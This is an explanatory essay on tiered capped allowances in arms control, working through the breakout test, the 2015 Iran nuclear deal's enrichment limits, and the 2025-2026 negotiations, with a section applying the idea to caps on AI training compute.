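# Tiered capped allowances: permitting limited, inspected research while suspending large-scale production

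## What a tiered capped allowance is and when it can work

A tiered capped allowance is a rule that leaves small amounts of an activity unrestricted, permits larger amounts under inspection, and forbids anything above a ceiling. It is meant for activities that people want to keep for research, medicine or industry but that could do great harm if they grew without limit. Governments have applied versions of it to enriched uranium, nerve agents and smallpox virus. More recently, researchers have proposed the same design for the training of new artificial intelligence (AI) models.

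### The parts of the arrangement

A complete allowance has six parts. Its drafters choose what to count, such as kilograms of material, machines or computer operations, and set a ceiling on it. They name the sites where inspected work is allowed, usually only a few, because inspectors can then treat the same work anywhere else as a violation without measuring its amount. They give somebody the right to inspect. They add an access guarantee, a binding promise that permitted users will get the material, machines or approval they need for allowed work. They also set an expiry date, because the ceiling may no longer fit as technology changes.

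Few real agreements have all six, though the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which capped uranium stocks, enrichment levels and centrifuges, comes close. The free tier is often found in an agreement's detailed provisions. For example, a state may ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to exempt nuclear material from its safeguards up to set limits, and to exempt gram quantities inside measuring instruments. The IAEA still requires reports on some of this exempt material.

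A total ban sets the ceiling at zero. It is simpler to check than an allowance, because any trace of the activity is evidence of a breach, but it also ends the research. Under a licensing system with no ceiling, the users' combined holdings can grow to a dangerous amount even if the regulator vets each user carefully. A reporting threshold makes an activity visible without limiting it. Under the IAEA's rules, for example, a state that exports semi-processed uranium to a country without nuclear weapons must tell the agency how much it sent and where, but the full inspection procedures begin only once the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

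### The line between safe and dangerous in 1946

A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal gave an early statement of the idea in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which it wrote for the US State Department in March 1946. The committee had to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. It rejected a complete international monopoly over the field, arguing that this would cause resentment and disrupt industry, and that the public might eventually stop supporting the security scheme.

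The committee sorted activities by whether they were dangerous. Making an atomic bomb requires finding raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 (the form of uranium that a bomb needs) in sufficient quantity and quality, and turning the product into a weapon. The committee classed an activity as dangerous if it accomplished one of these steps, or could with a subtle alteration, even if other controls covered the remaining steps. It therefore assigned uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives to an international authority. It did not class amounts of material as dangerous if they were small compared with what a bomb needs, or plants if their output was correspondingly small. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers without limit and run small research reactors.

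Power reactors fell in between. The committee had in mind large ones, of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, running on "denatured" fuel, which contains an added ingredient that makes it unsuitable for explosives. It would leave these to private or national operators under minimal supervision. It based this on what was in effect a breakout estimate, that somebody who seized the fuel from one reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

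The committee also saw that the safe activities depended on the dangerous ones. Only the international authority's plants could make fuel for the safe reactors, so national users would have had to rely on the authority for supply. The committee warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to re-examine it would not deserve confidence. It gave the example of denatured fuel, which new methods might one day make usable in a bomb.

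Unlike later allowances, the 1946 plan would have taken dangerous work away from nations altogether, because the committee judged in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that inspection alone was unworkable while rival nations competed in that work. The Soviet Union vetoed a version of the plan at the United Nations. Later agreements mostly left the dangerous machinery in national hands, so they rely on the kind of inspection that the committee distrusted.

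### Significant quantities and timely detection

Inspection by quantity requires deciding how much is too much. The standard safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the objective of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that the agreement defines neither term and that a group of technical advisers proposed numbers in 1977.

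A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion depends on the material diverted. The IAEA estimates a "conversion time" for each material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb, cautiously assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds of either, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Materials with shorter conversion times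 therefore need more frequent inspection. The detection goals Cochran quoted in 2005 were one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Cochran thought these standards too lax. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had argued that the significant quantities for weapons-usable material were about eight times too large. He also pointed out that the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time of 7 to 10 days, and that either period is far too short for diplomats to stop a state before it has a weapon. If he is right about the timing, even honest, well-funded inspection cannot by itself make a stock of weapons-grade metal safe. A cap can help by barring the state from holding a significant quantity of the metal.

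### The breakout test

These ideas combine into a single test. An allowance is tolerable if

**breakout time > detection time + response time.**

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn what the rule permits into a dangerous amount. Detection time runs from the first breach until inspectors confirm it. Response time runs from that confirmation until the other parties have stopped the violator or cancelled its advantage.

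Arms controllers have long used a standard like this. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. *Senate Executive Report 111-6* quoted that definition in 2010, when the Senate was considering the New START treaty with Russia, and added that the best verification deters violations.

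Each term on the right-hand side can be long. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that inspectors would notice an open violation within about two weeks. If the state hid its work, they would need to analyse environmental samples, which takes at least two months, and a second round would probably add another month. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* explains that the IAEA detects and reports violations, while states and the United Nations Security Council are responsible for enforcement. The strategist Fred Iklé argued in a 1961 article, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), that whether the violator gains depends on what happens politically and militarily after detection.

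To see how the test works, take an invented case in which a weapon needs 120 kg of some material. A treaty permits a country a stock of 20 kg and 100 machines, each of which makes 0.1 kg a month. Hospitals use all the output as it is made. If the country breaks the treaty and keeps everything, it is 100 kg short and makes 10 kg a month, so its breakout time is 10 months. Inspectors visit every three months and their laboratory takes another month, so the detection time is four months if the breach begins just after a visit. The other parties need four months to respond. Detection and response together take eight months, two fewer than the breakout time, so the allowance passes.

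| Change to the example | Breakout time (months) | Detection plus response (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Stock cap rises from 20 kg to 60 kg | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Inspectors visit every six months | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| New machines make twice as much | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Country has 50 hidden machines | 6.7 | 8 | −1.3 |

The country that installs better machines has broken no rule, because it still owns 100 machines and holds 20 kg, but those 100 machines now pose a greater danger than the old ones did. Negotiators choose whether to raise the stock cap, by contrast, and can offset a higher cap by lowering another limit. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) notes that several limits together set the breakout time. In the example, a 60 kg stock with only 60 machines brings the breakout time back to 10 months.

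The arithmetic assumes a sudden dash with known machines, but a violator may instead cheat slowly or in secret. Heinonen calls gradually stretching the limits "creep-out" and using secret plants "sneak-out". Slow theft is a particular problem at large sites, because the margin of error in inspectors' measurements grows with the amount of material passing through. Cochran estimated that a state with a large plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel could divert a significant quantity without detection in about a month, but would need a year with a pilot-size plant. Limiting the size of permitted sites therefore also makes the inspectors' count more reliable. A size limit does not help inspectors find secret sites, so they also need the right to look in places the state has not declared.

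### What is counted, who checks and what researchers get

Whether an actual allowance can pass the test depends first on how closely the counted quantity tracks the danger. In the nuclear case, the link is physical. Inspectors can count centrifuges, measure the mix of isotopes in a sample and find traces of fissile material, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the strength of the IAEA's system to this. In other fields, drafters have to cap a measurable proxy because they cannot measure the danger itself, and if the proxy is poor, the cap can fail even when every party obeys it.

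Who checks compliance matters as much, and checking involves more than visiting declared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of proposed AI agreements, divides the work into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, keeping newly made equipment from reaching anyone unmonitored, and finding hidden capacity that already exists. It also separates this technical work from the rules and from the institution that settles disputes and penalises violators. An agreement can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another.

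Researchers also need to know what they are sure to receive, because permission is worth little to a scientist who cannot obtain the material or whose application is never answered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 offers a model at the level of states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a reading of the treaty in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept safeguards. An access guarantee makes this kind of promise specific enough for a user to rely on, and gives those under the cap a reason to comply.

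### AI training, FLOP and chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Post-training is further training of an existing model, for example by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Inference is running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. All of this work can run on the same specialised chips, so the number of chips someone owns does not show what they are being used for. An Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations.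 The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would leave training below that level unrestricted.

The machines in the invented example doubled their output once. In AI, the stock of chips and the efficiency of training methods both keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growth in computing power affects the breakout test. In the model, two countries agree to pause, and the one behind secretly continues. The leader is safe if it can detect and respond to the violation before the follower catches up. A scheduled end to the pause can also protect the leader, because it then restarts even if it hasn't detected the violation.

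With illustrative numbers, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, because computing power keeps growing even though neither side's AI systems have advanced. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Gan also shows that deterrence is a weaker standard than the breakout test. Under the payoffs he assumes, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the first 12-month window is enough to deter cheating, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To stay safe as computing power grows, a pause would need a progressively tighter response standard, an earlier restart date, or further safeguards.

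## Capped uranium enrichment under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed to keep its uranium enrichment programme small and open to inspection for a fixed number of years in return for relief from economic sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, known together as the E3/EU+3. According to Defense One, the American negotiators were told to obtain a breakout time of one year and maintain it for at least a decade. The limits make most sense as a way of reaching that target.

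### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors and typically to about 90 per cent for weapons. Iran does this by turning uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning it in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect many in a cascade, which yields enriched uranium and a depleted waste known as tails.

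The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort this takes. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces it to an unpublished paper that the physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1941. The formula is

**SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)**

where P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed (the uranium that goes in), and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is the "value function", which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a mixture becomes purer in either of them:

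**V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))**

No uranium disappears along the way, so each kilogram of product requires (p − w)/(f − w) kilograms of feed.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves tails of 0.3 per cent. It needs 218.2 kg of feed and produces 217.2 kg of tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 SWU.

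Now suppose the plant starts with uranium at 3.67 per cent, the highest level the deal allowed, and leaves tails at the natural level. It needs only 30.2 kg of feed, and the same formula gives about 52 SWU. Nearly three-quarters of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is therefore complete by the time the uranium reaches 3.67 per cent. This is because most of the uranium-238 is already gone, leaving about 30 kg to process instead of 218 kg.

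### The limits and their expiry dates

*Annex I*, agreed by the E3/EU+3 and Iran, sets out the detailed limits. Most ran for 10 or 15 years from 16 January 2016, the day the deal took effect.

| What the deal limited | Ceiling | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | January 2031 |
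| Enriching centrifuges | 5,060 first-generation machines (IR-1s) at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz only | January 2031 |
| Fordow, a site inside a mountain | No uranium, and at most 1,044 IR-1s | January 2031 |
| Centrifuge research using uranium | Four advanced types, in small numbers | January 2026 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced types (IR-6 and IR-8) | None until January 2024, then up to 200 of each a year, without rotors | January 2026 |
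| Uranium at 20 per cent or above, separated plutonium, uranium metal | None | January 2031 |

These ceilings were far below what Iran already had. *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore 2015), a Harvard assessment whose contributors included both supporters and opponents of the deal, reports that Iran had about 19,500 installed centrifuges and nearly 12 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Iran had to remove about two-thirds of the machines and 98 per cent of the uranium.

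The negotiators defined the cap as the capacity of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, because better machines would have weakened a cap on numbers alone. Samore explains that the IAEA and Iran also had to agree on how to measure performance, so that a significant improvement in the IR-1 would exceed the cap.

A uranium cap would have achieved little if Iran could have made plutonium instead. Iran therefore agreed to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak to produce just over 1 kg of plutonium a year, down from 6 to 8 kg in the original design. It also agreed to send the reactor's spent fuel abroad for the reactor's lifetime, and not to extract plutonium from any spent fuel for at least 15 years.

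### Why breakout would have taken about a year

The 300 kg limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, which is about one-third fluorine by weight, so the limit allowed 202.8 kg of uranium. At 30.2 kg of feed for each kilogram of product, Iran could have turned that uranium into 6.7 kg of 90 per cent uranium, using about 350 SWU. If a bomb takes 25 kg, Iran would have had to make the other 18.3 kg from natural uranium, at 193 SWU per kilogram. That adds about 3,530 SWU, for a total of roughly 3,880 SWU.

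The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* used production data from Natanz to estimate that an IR-1 performed about 0.79 SWU a year. At 0.8 SWU each, 5,060 machines perform about 4,050 SWU a year and would need 11.5 months to produce 25 kg of 90 per cent uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity is slightly larger because it is 25 kg of uranium-235 alone, or about 28 kg of 90 per cent uranium, which would take 13 months.

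The same arithmetic shows what happens if one limit is missing and Iran keeps to the others.

| Missing limit | What Iran has instead | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 kg at 3.67 per cent and 5,060 IR-1s | 11.5 |
| Size of stock | At least 1,120 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67 per cent | 3.9 |
| Number of machines | The 18,472 IR-1s it had in 2013 | 3.2 |
| Type of machine | 5,060 machines, each four times as powerful | 2.9 |
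| Enrichment level | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 20 per cent | 1.2 |

The one-year figure depends on several caps together. The Wisconsin Project, which assumed a smaller bomb, likewise found that 5,060 centrifuges would need 12 months starting from natural uranium but only 2.9 months starting from a large enough low-enriched stock. A Belfer Center policy brief warned that letting the stock grow by about 100 kg a month would soon halve the breakout time, even if Iran installed no more centrifuges. So even in the nuclear case, the negotiators had to limit at least the size of the stock, its enrichment level, and the number and power of the centrifuges.

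The result also depends on assumptions about centrifuge output and Iran's behavior. If each IR-1 performed 1 SWU a year, the top of the range that the Washington Institute reported, breakout would take about nine months. A larger dispute concerned whether Iran would reinstall roughly 1,000 more powerful centrifuges, called IR-2ms, that it had to put in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* reports that the American twelve-month estimate assumed it would not. The institute thinks Iran would have, and points to how quickly it did so after 2018. If all 1,000 were four times as powerful as an IR-1 and ran from the first day, breakout would take six to seven months. Installing them would take time, however, and Samore notes that Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium and might have met unexpected technical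 problems.

Breakout time also covers only producing the material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites former American officials who thought turning the material into a weapon could take about another year. The association, a Washington group that supports the deal, adds that a single untested bomb would be of little military use to Iran. Building several would take more material and time.

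### What researchers could do and what they would receive

The deal divided centrifuge research roughly into unrestricted, inspected and prohibited tiers. Iranian scientists, including those at universities, could model new designs on computers without approval. They could test listed designs under inspection, for example with a single IR-5 or a cascade of up to ten IR-4s. They could test the IR-6 and IR-8 in small cascades, which could grow to 30 machines after eight and a half years. For ten years, they could not build a prototype of any new design without approval from the Joint Commission, on which each party had a seat.

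The tests were not supposed to add to Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Iran had to weld the pipes in the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades so that the enriched and depleted gas mixed again at the end. Researchers could measure how well a machine worked, but they could not take away the uranium it had enriched.

The Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, runs on uranium enriched to about 20 per cent, well above the cap, so the E3/EU+3 and Iran agreed that Iran would buy the fuel abroad. If no supplier would sign a contract, the E3/EU+3 would provide the uranium for the reactor's lifetime, in batches of about 5 kg. They would send each new batch only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had made the previous one into fuel or into targets for isotope production. Iran had to give two years' notice, and the uranium was to be available six months before that period ended.

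This access guarantee was unusually specific, with a quantity, a timetable and a supplier of last resort. It was also fairly safe. The reactor uses roughly 5 to 7 kg a year, according to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026), whereas a bomb would require more than 100 kg of uranium at this level. Finished fuel is also harder to misuse than gas, because a state would first have to convert it back. The deal therefore exempted approved fuel from the 300 kg limit and barred Iran from building a plant for that conversion for 15 years.

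Iran received fuel from Russia in small shipments, and by May 2025 it had enough for seven or eight years. Davenport attributes this reserve partly to Iran's past difficulty in obtaining fuel. If that is right, a user who doubts that supplies will continue may build the kind of reserve that a cap is meant to prevent.

### Inspections and disputed sites

The IAEA could visit the enrichment buildings at Natanz every day. It used electronic seals, measured enrichment continuously, and monitored the centrifuges in storage. Iran could take a centrifuge out of storage only to replace a broken one, and inspectors had to confirm the fault first.

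Checks at Natanz could not rule out a secret enrichment plant elsewhere. Such a plant would need both uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors tracked the supply of each. Iran agreed to let them monitor its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years. For 20 years, they could also count its key centrifuge parts (rotor tubes and bellows) and monitor the equipment used to make them. To supply a secret plant undetected, Iran would have had to divert material past these checks or build separate mines and workshops.

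Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a supplement to its safeguards agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. Iran was to apply it provisionally at first and seek its parliament's approval later.

A separate procedure covered sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to settle the matter. If they did not, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, either by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply. Iran could not block a decision, even with the support of Russia and China.

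Critics of the deal wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere" and thought 24 days would give Iran time to hide evidence. NIAC's *The Deal Cuts Off Iran's Pathways to a Nuclear Weapon*, from an advocacy group that supported the deal, replied that traces of nuclear material at an enrichment site would remain detectable for months or years. That reply is weaker for work that involves no uranium. Samore thought inspectors and intelligence agencies would very probably find a secret enrichment plant but would be less likely to find weapons research or covert work on centrifuges. The 24 days also began only with the formal request for access, and the exchange of questions before that request had no deadline.

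### The record from 2016 to 2025

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal. Sixteen days later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran had no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, had not enriched above 3.67 per cent and had accumulated no enriched uranium from research. Its enriched stock contained 123.9 kg of uranium, below the limit of 202.8 kg. Inspectors had visited every site they needed to see under the Additional Protocol, although the IAEA added that more timely and proactive cooperation from Iran would increase confidence. The agency was still evaluating whether Iran had any undeclared nuclear activities. It put the cost of the monitoring at €9.2 million a year.

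The United States reimposed sanctions, and a year after the US withdrawal from the deal, Iran announced that it would begin to exceed the limits unless the remaining parties offset the damage from the sanctions. Iran exceeded the limit on its enriched uranium stockpile on 1 July 2019, according to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019). By June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5 per cent with more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines, and held 1,088 kg of enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association estimated that Iran's breakout time was then three to six months.

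Inspections continued after Iran began exceeding the caps. Iran told the IAEA about its breaches in advance, and the agency measured them. But in February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal altogether, including the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that the agency can never restore its continuous record of Iran's centrifuges, rotors and ore. A future agreement would therefore have to begin without a reliable count of Iran's centrifuges.

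The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Its three enrichment plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges. Raising uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 2.2 separative work units per kilogram of product if the tails are left at 20 per cent. In theory, the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the deal could have made 25 kg of 90 per cent uranium from this stock in about five days, and the whole stock could have yielded about ten times that. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, Iran suspended cooperation, and by September the agency could no longer determine where the uranium was.

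### Criticisms and replies

Opponents objected in 2015 that the limits would expire whether or not Iran's intentions had changed. Iran reportedly planned to replace its IR-1s with a few thousand centrifuges, each three to five times as powerful, by the end of year 13. Some of Samore's contributors expected a breakout time of a few months by year 15, while others expected a few weeks. After year 15, Iran could have enriched any amount of uranium to any level under ordinary safeguards. Opponents wanted limits that lasted longer or ended only when inspectors had verified a change in Iran's behaviour.

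In reply, a War on the Rocks article argued that the ten-year expiry was unimportant because 20 years of monitoring for centrifuge parts and 25 for uranium would prevent Iran from building a secret supply chain. This does not address the fear that Iran would build a large plant legally. Samore thought Iran was more likely to expand gradually after year 15 than to make a sudden dash for a bomb, and expected other countries to be reluctant to restore sanctions after 15 years of compliance. Supporters also argued that without a deal Iran could have expanded immediately, with less monitoring. They hoped that trade and a lower risk of war would weaken Iranians who wanted a bomb, whereas opponents expected Iran to remain as hostile to the United States as before.

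In a related objection about centrifuge research, the Bipartisan Policy Center argued that building IR-6s and IR-8s from year eight would give Iran a "surge capacity" when the main limits ended. As safeguards, the machines would have no rotors until year ten and would stay in monitored storage. These measures would have slowed Iran's use of the machines before the limits expired, but they were not meant to prevent it afterwards. Supporters pointed out that Iran could have done more research and larger tests without the deal.

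Critics also objected that Iran kept its skills and equipment, since it could store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) took the breaches as proof that Iran could easily reverse the restrictions. *Reported U.S. Demands on Iran Fall Short of Eliminating Tehran's Threat* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, calls the deal "fatally flawed" and argues that a country with enrichment plants needs only a political decision to enrich to higher levels. FDD wants Iran to give up enrichment entirely.

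The Arms Control Association answers that no restriction can erase knowledge, and that American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical ability to build a bomb. It argues that limits can only buy time, which governments must use to influence Iran's decision. In *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), the association calls the deal effective and verifiable, and blames the United States for leaving while Iran was complying. But it accepts that the 2015 terms no longer fit, because Iran's programme has changed so much since.

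## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 for limited enrichment in Iran

Since the spring of 2025, the United States, Iran and several mediators have proposed replacements for the 2015 deal. The proposals differ on whether Iran may enrich uranium at all, to what level, and how long it must first suspend enrichment. By early December 2026 the United States and Iran had agreed on none of these points, and the war that began in February 2026 had not ended.

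### The offers before the war

In the spring of 2025, the United States reportedly offered to let Iran enrich uranium to about 3 per cent, a level suited to power reactors, and only in plants above ground. The offer also included a regional consortium whose members would share enrichment and the resulting fuel. Aircraft can destroy a surface plant far more easily than one inside a mountain, so the above-ground rule would have shortened the time other countries needed to respond to a breach. The two sides had held five rounds of talks when Israel attacked Iran in June.

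After that, American officials publicly demanded that Iran enrich nothing. Kurdistan24's *پیشنهاد «غنیسازی صفر» آمریکا به ایران در نشست شورای امنیت* (2025) reports that the American deputy envoy Morgan Ortagus said at the United Nations Security Council on 23 December 2025 that there could be no enrichment inside Iran. Iran's ambassador replied that this contradicted the country's rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

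Iran made its own offer in Geneva on 26 February 2026, when its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner. Davenport reconstructed the terms from officials who knew them. Iran would pause enrichment for several years and then enrich to as much as 20 per cent, in amounts based on the needs of research reactors, most of which it had yet to build. It would run up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, accumulate no enriched gas and accept broad IAEA oversight. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

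The White House wanted no enrichment, the dismantling of Iran's nuclear facilities and the removal of all its enriched gas. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, reported "substantial progress", and the two sides planned technical talks for 2 March, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

### How much enrichment a research reactor needs

The Tehran Research Reactor, whose fuel supply the 2015 deal guaranteed, shows how large a research allowance has to be. The United States supplied the 5-megawatt reactor, which started up in 1967 on weapons-grade fuel. Argentina later converted it to use fuel enriched to 20 per cent, as it still does. The reactor uses 5 to 7 kg of fuel a year, and Iran had 45.5 kg in finished fuel assemblies in May 2025.

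Witkoff told reporters after the February attack that Iran was stockpiling this fuel to enrich it towards weapons grade. The whole reserve contained about 9 kg of uranium-235, which is too little for a bomb, since one takes about 22.5 kg.

Iran would also have had to extract the solid uranium from the fuel's metal casing and turn it back into gas. Israel had destroyed Iran's conversion plant in June 2025, and Davenport notes that American intelligence had reported no attempt to rebuild it by March 2026. Iran's stock in June 2025 also included 184.1 kg of 20 per cent uranium already in gas form, in theory enough to produce about 40 kg at 90 per cent. A research allowance can therefore permit a fairly large amount of finished fuel if it strictly limits uranium gas.

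Enrichment capacity matters even more. The Tehran reactor uses about 7 kg of 20 per cent uranium a year. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 270 SWU if the plant leaves tails of 0.3 per cent, which about 54 IR-6s could provide at 5 SWU each a year. Iran asked for up to 30 cascades. At 174 machines each, a typical size for its IR-6 cascades, these would have held about 5,200 machines and performed 26,100 SWU a year. That is enough to make about 680 kg of 20 per cent uranium annually, roughly a hundred times what the reactor uses.

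| Permitted capacity | SWU a year | Time to make 25 kg at 90 per cent from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for the Tehran reactor | 270 | 18 years |
| The 2015 cap of 5,060 IR-1s | 4,050 | 14 months |
| 30 cascades of IR-6s | 26,100 | 2.2 months |

These times apply only if Iran starts with no enriched uranium, so its promise not to accumulate gas was valuable. If it had 116 kg of 20 per cent gas, the 30 cascades could produce 25 kg at 90 per cent in about five days. Witkoff complained that enriching to 20 per cent would "peel off two months" from the process. By this estimate, a large stock of 20 per cent gas would indeed save about two months, but Iran had offered not to hold one. Davenport criticises Witkoff for judging the enrichment level without considering the stock or the number of centrifuges.

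Even so, two months is short, because inspectors might need two weeks to notice an open violation, and other governments would then have to act. Davenport thought the offer was too permissive, though she took it for an opening bid. She also thought Iran's ten-year reactor plan was too ambitious, since Iran has often announced reactors that it never built. Counting reactors that did not exist raised Iran's estimate of its need, and would therefore raise any allowance based on that estimate.

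### The offer of free fuel

Witkoff said he had offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors to test its motives. He reasoned that if Iran only wanted medical isotopes, it would take the fuel and abandon enrichment. By his account, the Iranians called the offer "an assault on our dignity" and insisted on their right to enrich. He concluded that enrichment was all they had wanted.

Davenport does not dispute that Iran wanted enrichment for its own sake. She disagrees that this revealed bad faith, because Iran has long treated enrichment as a matter of national sovereignty and has consistently rejected any agreement that required it to stop permanently. In her view, Witkoff learned nothing new from the refusal about whether Iran wanted a bomb.

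The promised fuel was also worth less to Iran than its price suggests, because Iran would have given up an industry that takes years to rebuild in return for shipments that Washington could stop at any time. The United States had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying, and had joined Israel's strikes in June 2025 while talks were under way. American fuel would also have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and Davenport found no sign that Witkoff had addressed this. Under the 2015 guarantee, Iran had a supply timetable and kept a working enrichment plant that it could fall back on if deliveries stopped.

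American officials had reasons to doubt Iran's promises too. A pause would leave Iran with its expertise and any surviving centrifuges, and Iran was refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites. Without inspections, the United States could not have confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching or that it was not accumulating gas.

Delivering several years' supply in advance would make a fuel guarantee more credible. Such a supply can stay well short of the amount needed for a bomb, as the reactor's existing reserve does. But Witkoff had taken that reserve as evidence of deception, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on how large a reserve was legitimate.

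### The Islamabad memorandum and its collapse

Pakistan mediated a ceasefire on 7 April 2026. That month the White House still called its opposition to enrichment in Iran a "red line", but by May President Trump was reportedly willing to accept a 20-year suspension instead of a permanent ban, according to Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*. i24NEWS's *Iran presents US 3-step plan*, which cites Al Jazeera, reports that Iran proposed a freeze of up to 15 years, followed by enrichment to 3.6 per cent, and refused to dismantle its nuclear facilities. If both reports are accurate, the two sides were only five years apart on the length of a pause.

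In mid-June the United States and Iran signed the Islamabad memorandum, an interim agreement to end the war and negotiate a final deal within 60 days, or longer if both agreed. The text in Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US* postponed most nuclear questions. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The parties would decide later what to do with Iran's enriched uranium, but at a minimum Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. They would also "discuss" enrichment and Iran's nuclear needs. In the meantime, Iran would maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, and the United States would impose no new sanctions.

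The memorandum contained no enrichment ceiling and no general right of inspection. Inspectors did not know the state of Iran's programme when the parties signed, so they could not tell whether Iran was preserving that state. The Arms Control Association called the agreement "flawed but welcome" because it reopened negotiations. The association proposed to judge any final deal by essentially the breakout test, that is, by whether the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb and whether inspectors would detect a breach early enough for others to respond.

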